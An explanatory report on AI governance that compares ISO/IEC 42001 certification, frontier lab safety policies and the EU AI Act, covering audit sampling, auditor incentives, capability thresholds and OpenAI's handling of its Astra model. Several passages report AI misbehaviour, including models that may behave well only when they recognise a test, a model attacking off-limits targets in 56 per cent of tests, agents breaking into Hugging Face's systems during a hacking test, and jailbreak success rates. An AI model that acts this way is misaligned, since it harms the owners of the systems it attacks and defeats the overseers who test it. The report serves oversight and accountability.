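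As another safeguard, a certification body needs insurance against injury, damage or financial loss, in proportion to its clients' turnover. ISO/IEC explain that this insurance concerns breaches of organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001 and is "not product liability".

### What a sample can miss

In six days, nobody can read every record a company keeps, so auditors take samples. Suppose that 5 per cent of Alder's changes to its agent lack the required risk assessment and that an auditor draws 20 changes at random from a large file. Each has a 95 per cent chance of being in order, so the chance that all 20 are in order is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

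0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such audits would therefore find nothing wrong. Rarer faults are harder still to find.

| Share of records with a defect | Chance that 20 random records show none | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

If an auditor checks 20 records and finds no defects, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the defect rate is below about 14 per cent. This may be good enough for filing errors, but it gives little assurance where a single unassessed change could cause a disaster.

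Repeated audits make the fault more likely to be found. If it persists and the auditors draw 20 fresh records at the first audit and at each of two surveillance audits, the chance that they miss it every time falls to about 5 per cent, although Alder would hold its certificate in the meantime.

Auditors don't always sample at random. An experienced auditor may go straight to urgent fixes made late on a Friday, where lapses are more likely, and do better than the table suggests. If the company chooses which records to show her, she may do much worse. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every defect in the records she checks, but she may accept a poor risk assessment even though she would notice a missing one.

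Some certification bodies acknowledge these limits on the certificate itself. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), which covers Amazon's information security under ISO/IEC 27001, refers to the inherent limitations of sampling and is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". ISO/IEC 42006 requires AI certificates to include a statement that they do not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. They must also identify the version of the statement of applicability they are based on, so a customer can ask for that document to see which controls the auditors considered.

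### Who holds a certificate, and for what

The large AI companies have mostly defined the scope of their certificates by product. According to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, the certificate that Amazon's cloud business AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, the business assistant Q Business, and two tools for reading documents and transcribing speech. The surveillance audit a year later produced no findings. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refer customers to the certificate for the services covered, and warn that using a certified service does not make a customer's own organisation certified.

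Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its assistants for office work. In a separate announcement, Microsoft adds Security Copilot and the models it offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's. Microsoft can manage how it offers OpenAI's models to customers, but presumably not how OpenAI trains them.

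None of these three companies mentions training runs, research or its staff's use of unreleased models when describing what its certificate covers. Google also doesn't name Google DeepMind, which wrote its lab safety policy. Such activities may still be covered, because the formal scope statement may be more detailed than a web page for customers. Microsoft keeps its scope statements on its Service Trust Portal, and Google refers readers to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates.

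IBM's certificate covers the Granite family of language models, so its scope is more likely to include training. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, write that the audit examined governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. They also describe how IBM tracks the licences and origins of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. IBM doesn't claim that the certificate extends to its other AI research or to internal use of other models.

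OpenAI describes the widest scope. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, its AI management system covers its consumer and business AI products and models, in its roles as an AI producer and an AI provider. Sensiba describes a producer as an organisation responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying products that use AI. On that reading, the scope should include training the models that OpenAI sells. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the scope also includes experimental models or models that only its own staff use.

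Outsiders would also have trouble checking the scope of OpenAI's certification. The company displays a badge for ISO 42001 certification but doesn't name the certification body beside it. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of the standards that apply to each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications but not this one.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, describing it as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The announcement mentioned policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems but did not state the certificate's scope. It directed readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate itself. A help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API lists ISO/IEC 42001 among Anthropic's credentials. Neither that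 page nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a scope. These public descriptions don't show whether the certificate covers training runs, internal use and research.

The gap matters because much of the danger that lab safety policies address arises before a product exists. A model may show a dangerous ability during training, a thief may copy it, or employees may give it access to internal systems months before any customer can buy it.

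Auditors assess the management system behind a company's AI products, but companies sometimes add to confusion about this by speaking as if the products themselves had passed. Google writes that its products "are certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", and David Cox, who leads IBM's work on AI models, welcomed certification "for our flagship Granite models".

### When the audited company pays the auditor

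Anthropic, AWS and IBM all hired the same certification body, Schellman. Like its competitors, Schellman is paid by the companies it audits. Most clients would rather have a certificate than a long list of faults, so a certification body with a reputation for failing clients risks losing them to a more lenient one.

Gauthier and Leist's account of the IBM audit shows how close an auditor and its client can be. They praise Schellman for its "steadfast independence" and, in the next sentence, for a "trusted, long-term relationship" with IBM. They also quote Schellman's chief executive, who calls IBM's certificate a major milestone for the whole field. The process took less than three months and ended with no nonconformities. Either good preparation or an undemanding auditor could explain that result, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell which.

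Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested how much the payment arrangement matters. Many polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to commission an environmental audit every year, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They left about half under the old arrangement and moved the others, selected at random, to a new one in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

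Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

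The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt what they report, but it has two limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the results can't establish how much of the effect came from the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus. Also, a second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether Alder's risk assessments are adequate. This could make the problem worse for management systems, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false number.

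Accreditation bodies enforce rules that address some conflicts of interest. According to NABCB, a certification body may not sell advice on management systems. If one of its staff has advised a client, the usual remedy is to keep that person off the client's audit for two years. If the certification body has carried out internal audits of a management system, it must normally wait two years before certifying that system. It must also examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

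ISO/IEC 42006 goes further for AI by barring a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from recommending specific solutions during an audit. The body also can't avoid the ban on carrying out clients' internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments.

These are sensible rules against firms assessing their own work, but the client still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. The Gujarat experiment changed those features. Accreditation bodies provide some outside scrutiny, but they too charge fees to the firms they oversee. A system closer to the Gujarat reform would pay for audits from a common fund, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some audits without knowing the first result, but neither standard requires any of these measures.

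### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. Many workers couldn't escape because exits were locked and windows were barred.

RINA, an Italian certification body accredited for SA8000, had issued the certificate after a local partner inspected the factory. In 2020, a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. The auditors could not have been expected to foresee arson, but part of their job was to check the escape routes, which have to work whatever the cause of a fire.

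ISO/IEC 42006 would forbid RINA's arrangement, because it bans certification bodies from outsourcing audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The ban still doesn't help with conditions that change after the auditors leave, or that managers improve for the visit. For example, a factory can unlock its doors for a day, and a software company can write its missing risk assessments in the week before stage 2.

The factory disaster shows that accredited certification can fail on something as basic as a fire exit, which an inspector can check by trying the door. A single case can't establish how often certificates miss serious dangers, or whether certified factories are safer on average than others. Many of the weaknesses that matter at an AI company are harder to see than a faulty fire exit. At Alder, an auditor who suspected that records had been put in order just before the audit would have to compare the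 date on each risk assessment with the date of the release it was supposed to precede.

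## How a lab safety policy works

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide which risks it will accept, and an auditor can't fail a company for deciding badly. A frontier developer publishes part of that decision in its lab safety policy.

The policies change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version that year. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company was considering another update by November. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but in September it still used version 2's definition of a critical cyber capability to assess its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

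### The risks covered

All three policies deal with extreme harm. Anthropic's applies to dangers such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems" and leaves lesser ones to the company's usage policy and other work. If a coding agent like Alder's changed the wrong repository, an AI management system should cover the incident, but a lab safety policy normally would not.

Anthropic's policy names four dangers. People with basic scientific training could use a model to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Well-funded teams could use a model to design new types. AI systems could sabotage the work people entrust to them. AI could also speed up research so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready.

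OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible to qualify. Less well understood dangers go into separate research categories while OpenAI works out how to test for them. This is practical because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it, but a severe danger can stay outside the main part of the policy because nobody has found a way to measure it.

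The companies disagree about which dangers their policies should cover. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI restricted Astra because of its cyberattack capability. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework.

### Capability thresholds

A threshold has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is whether a model lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. "Otherwise" means,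 for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never find a large increase in danger.

The threshold for automated research is harder to apply. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at double its normal rate and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause.

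Doubling has a precise meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and also make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain. Two such years give:

9 × 9 = 81

Progress at double the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

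The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. If human researchers were running out of ideas, progress without AI might fall to a threefold gain a year while AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, but the actual pace would be no faster than before. Under the July 2026 revision, this case doesn't count, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of a runaway acceleration.

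Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and two of its statements from November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. On 9 November, it published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and tests, for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in a stock market filing the next day that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

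The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy defines a model as "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and some of the company's strongest commitments apply only to such models. A finding about models that don't exist yet leaves it somewhat unclear when those commitments begin.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, counts these among the update's main improvements.

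### Tests and their timing

Developers test a model's dangerous abilities with substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or attacks on practice computer systems, and infer the real ability from the results. Direct tests would be unethical, since they could mean letting someone try to start a pandemic with the model's help. A poor result is reassuring only if the testers did their best to get the model to perform well, a practice known as elicitation. A model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed with ten attempts and a set of software tools.

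METR's comparison of twelve policies found provisions on elicitation in seven, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not in the policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. METR also did not list xAI among the companies with rules on how often to test or when to halt development, though it did find arrangements for accountability and for updating the policy. Meta's policy had all of these elements. On METR's reading, xAI's policy was different in kind from the others because it lacked several of the rules that connect a test result to a decision.

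Anthropic no longer names the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff must instead gather evidence and present their argument in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

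Such models are largely missing from the companies' public descriptions of their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so the policy's coverage of them is important. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This deadline is less strict than it looks, because the 30 days start at the determination and staff could already have been using the model for some time.

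OpenAI staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and approval for a release is based on both. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, then a wider assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

### What a threshold triggers

Anthropic sets out its safeguards in two columns, one for its own plans and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the two columns largely match, and Anthropic expects its own measures to meet its recommendation for the industry. It filters requests and answers with classifiers, which are AI systems trained to spot dangerous content. It also exempts some trusted users from the filters, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects its models against theft.

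For new kinds of weapon, the columns differ, and a reader can see that Anthropic's firm plans fall short of what it thinks the danger calls for. It recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded attackers could get past their filters or steal their models. It says this would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers about them.

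Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It had earlier promised adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did, but it now declines to follow the industry recommendations unconditionally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a fair defence, but the change weakens the link between threshold and safeguard that made these policies distinctive, because crossing a threshold now mainly obliges Anthropic to explain itself.

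Anthropic still has some obligations to delay, which depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will match those protections, and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which is arguably the most dangerous situation. In cases its commitments don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

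Anthropic publishes its other plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not binding. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared the results with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Outsiders can easily check a goal with a deadline, except that Anthropic also wrote the comparison used to judge whether it had succeeded.

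OpenAI's framework ties safeguards more firmly to capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online when version 2 appeared, objects that the framework doesn't state a level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could have required, for instance, that a team of skilled attackers fail to get past the filters in a month of trying. Without such a standard, the people who approve a release also decide how much risk reduction is enough.

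### Who decides and who can object

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway.

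OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its framework in April 2026. According to the newsletter analysis, the section is thin because the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

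Banks and other large companies often organise such checks as three lines of defence. The first line is the people who do the work and manage its risks day to day. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who set the rules and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit. Its staff take no part in the work they examine, and they report to the board, so executives cannot hide an unwelcome finding from the board.

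At Anthropic, the researchers who train and test models are the first line. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, receives reports of violations, and approves development and deployment decisions. The role resembles a second line, except that the officer shares responsibility for decisions that a second line would normally challenge.

The third line is weaker still. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but doesn't require the reviewers to be independent of the people they review. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without judging whether its conclusions are sound.

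A proper internal audit department could do more. Its staff might pick ten internal models, compare the date of each risk analysis with the date employees first had access, and ask the testers whether they had enough time. The board would then have a source of information besides the executives it is supposed to oversee. However, audits slow people down, and auditors can become timid when executives control their budget.

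ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than Anthropic's policy on this point because it requires internal auditors to be impartial. Anthropic must run such audits on everything its certificate covers, but that includes the Responsible Scaling Policy only if the company has made the policy part of its AI management system.

Anthropic's employees have better opportunities to object. They can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and tell the board about all such reports every quarter. At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report, so they can compare it with the public version.

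### What the public sees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, has a section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Its argument consists of eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims use weaker terms, such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

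Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If two independent checks would each miss a problem one time in five, both would miss it one time in 25. If they share a blind spot, the chance that both miss the problem could still be one in five. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could be such a blind spot. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass several checks that it should fail.

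The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments when they can also manipulate the evidence. Claude's review could still catch mistakes, but it provides little independent evidence about Claude.

Anthropic may remove confidential material from the public version, but must disclose each redaction. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions are so extensive that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. The policy also excludes teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. No such rule applies to a certification body, which could earn all its revenue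 from AI companies' fees.

METR reviewed one section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data, and METR was free to disagree publicly, so its review was a more thorough check than a reading of the public text.

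However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question about which it was unsure.

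### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a policy works under pressure. The company had treated its new models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. In an earlier post, OpenAI explained that such a model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

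A model is Critical if it can find such flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. The framework defined Critical, but OpenAI had to judge how much weight to give a suspicion that Astra met that definition. It chose to warn the public rather than wait for firmer evidence.

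In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company says it paused because of the break-in, so the episode can't show whether the threshold alone would have been enough to stop work.

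OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The framework required protection during development of a Critical model, but OpenAI itself wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them.

The company confirmed the designation on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to turn known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control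 of a well-protected operating system.

Despite these impressive results, the wording of the threshold left room for argument. The first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples mostly involved browsers and one operating system. Someone who wanted to release the model quickly could have argued that this was not yet "many". OpenAI took the more cautious reading, which made its own release harder.

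OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers, monitoring and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky.

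OpenAI tested whether the model might attack systems without permission by giving it very hard tasks alongside tempting off-limits targets. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. As with Alder's clean tasks, Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The framework required it to reach such a conclusion but set no pass mark for refusals or unauthorised attacks, so OpenAI's leaders relied on their own judgement in deciding that 91.5 per cent was enough in combination with the other protections.

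The restrictions on access follow from the same judgement. Only a small group of testers could initially use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a model that refuses such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also wrongly flag ordinary users' legitimate activity as an attack and interrupt it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

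The framework gave OpenAI a definition to test against and a reason to put protections in place before release, and outsiders can compare the published evidence with the published threshold. But OpenAI decided what the evidence meant at every step, and it also wanted to sell the model.

### The policies beside ISO/IEC 42001

Most parts of a lab safety policy have a counterpart in the standard.

| Part of the decision | Lab safety policies | ISO/IEC 42001 |
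|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | A few catastrophic risks, named in the policy | The organisation sets its scope (4.3) and identifies its own risks (6.1.2) |
| Point at which to act | Capability thresholds | Risk criteria that the organisation chooses (6.1.1) |
| Tests and timing | Tests for dangerous abilities, before release and in some cases during internal use | Risk assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes (8.2); testing control (A.6.2.4) |
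| Safeguards | Protections linked to each threshold, with varying firmness | Controls that the organisation judges necessary, listed in the statement of applicability (6.1.3) |
| Who decides | Senior executives, with some oversight by the board | Top management assigns roles (5.3); designated managers accept the remaining risk (6.1.3) |
| Who can object | At Anthropic, staff with several reporting channels | A process for reporting concerns (A.3.3) |
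| Internal review | At Anthropic, a regular review with no stated rule on independence | Impartial internal audit (9.2) and management review (9.3) |
| Publication | The policy and reports on models, with redactions | The organisation decides what to communicate and to whom (7.4) |
| Outside check | Reviewers that the developer selects | Certification bodies, under separate standards and accreditation |
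| Changes | At Anthropic, board approval and a public list of changes | Planned changes to the management system (6.3) |

Both ISO/IEC 42001 and lab safety policies involve assigning roles, assessing risks and reviewing the results, but only the policies connect named capabilities to named safeguards. Under ISO/IEC 42001, OpenAI could have done as Birch did, accepting the risk of cyberattacks and releasing Astra without restrictions. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to compare the model with a published definition of a critical cyber capability, and to explain its reasoning publicly if it decided that strong evidence was not enough.

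The standard's advantage over a lab safety policy is its established certification scheme. The scheme has weaknesses, but an outsider knows what the auditors were supposed to do. The closest equivalent for a lab safety policy is Anthropic's annual review of its own procedures, which has no common criteria for comparing results between companies. Anthropic admits that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for the more demanding review of Risk Reports, and describes its approach as an experiment.

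## How laws give standards and safety policies binding force

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and lab safety policies began as voluntary promises. Legislators have since attached legal consequences to both standards and safety policies. For high-risk AI systems, the EU sets the duties itself and presumes that a company following an approved standard has met them. For the most capable models, the EU and several American states expect the developer to write a safety policy, and in some cases to publish it, follow it or have it audited.

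### Article 17 and high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems largely as the EU regulates products. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as a medical device, or if it is used for a sensitive purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or policing. Software that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while Alder's coding agent normally would not.

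Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, to have a quality management system. The article lists thirteen elements. Many would be familiar to a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, such as procedures for testing, data management, record-keeping and assigning responsibility. Others exist only because of the law, including a strategy for complying with the Act, a system for monitoring the product after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents and communicating with the authorities.

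Suppose the firm that sells the ranking software discovers that the software has been marking women down. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the firm would correct the fault, remove its cause and decide for itself whom to tell. Under the AI Act, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, which the firm would have to report within 15 days. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

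None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A version of the ranking software released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without the quality management system, as long as the firm did not significantly change its design. The Omnibus also lets some small companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way.

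### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer that relies on one is "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding legislation. This effect, known as the presumption of conformity, matters most when someone questions a provider's compliance. If an authority thinks a provider has broken the law despite following the standard, the authority has to show why. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that these satisfy the law.

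The standard for Article 17 is EN 18286. The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023 and amended its request in 2025. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafted EN 18286 and sent it out for comment in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes it as the first harmonised standard supporting the AI Act and confirms that providers who implement it gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

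The presumption covers only that article. A high-risk system must also meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, for which JTC 21 has been preparing separate standards. If poor training data made the ranking software discriminate against women, even an exemplary quality management system would not make the software lawful.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not carry the presumption

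Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001. The "EN" marks a European standard, which is easily confused with a harmonised one. A European standard becomes harmonised only when the European Commission has requested and cited it. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems.

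Under ISO/IEC 42001, risk can include good effects, but the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Birch could skip its safety tests for the sake of growth and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001. If it sold a high-risk system, however, it could not use growth to justify leaving people exposed to a danger that the Act required it to reduce.

EN 18286 also gives "quality" an unusual meaning. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), quality can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers, whereas ISO's general definition refers to the requirements of customers and other interested parties. An employer that buys the ranking software might be pleased with it because it fills vacancies quickly, but under EN 18286 the software would still be of poor quality if it violated the applicants' rights. The draft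 includes an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights.

The table draws mainly on *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), slides for the certification body BSI that compare the two standards.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor examines | The organisation and its AI management system | A quality management system for a defined set of AI systems |
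| Leadership, planning, support | Covered | Covered, with high overlap |
| Design and testing | Process requirements and selectable controls | Requirements for each AI system |
| Data management | Selectable controls | Required procedures |
| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each product as the Act requires |
| Strategy for complying with the Act | None | Required |
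| Reporting serious incidents to authorities | None | Required |
| Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | No | Yes |

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has a useful start, but most of what it still lacks would connect its procedures to a particular product and to the authorities. Naderi and colleagues describe the overlap as their own assessment, and their employer sells training and certification in this field. On one slide, they also tell customers that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system "will be required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". This overstates the law, because for most of the listed sensitive purposes, including hiring, providers assess their own systems before sale, and the authorities can investigate later.

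A company outside the high-risk category can still use parts of EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47 per cent of the clauses at such a company, and another 37 per cent after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16 per cent lose their meaning because they depend on duties the company doesn't have. Alder might use the clauses on testing and changes to its product, but it would gain no presumption of conformity because Article 17 does not apply to it.

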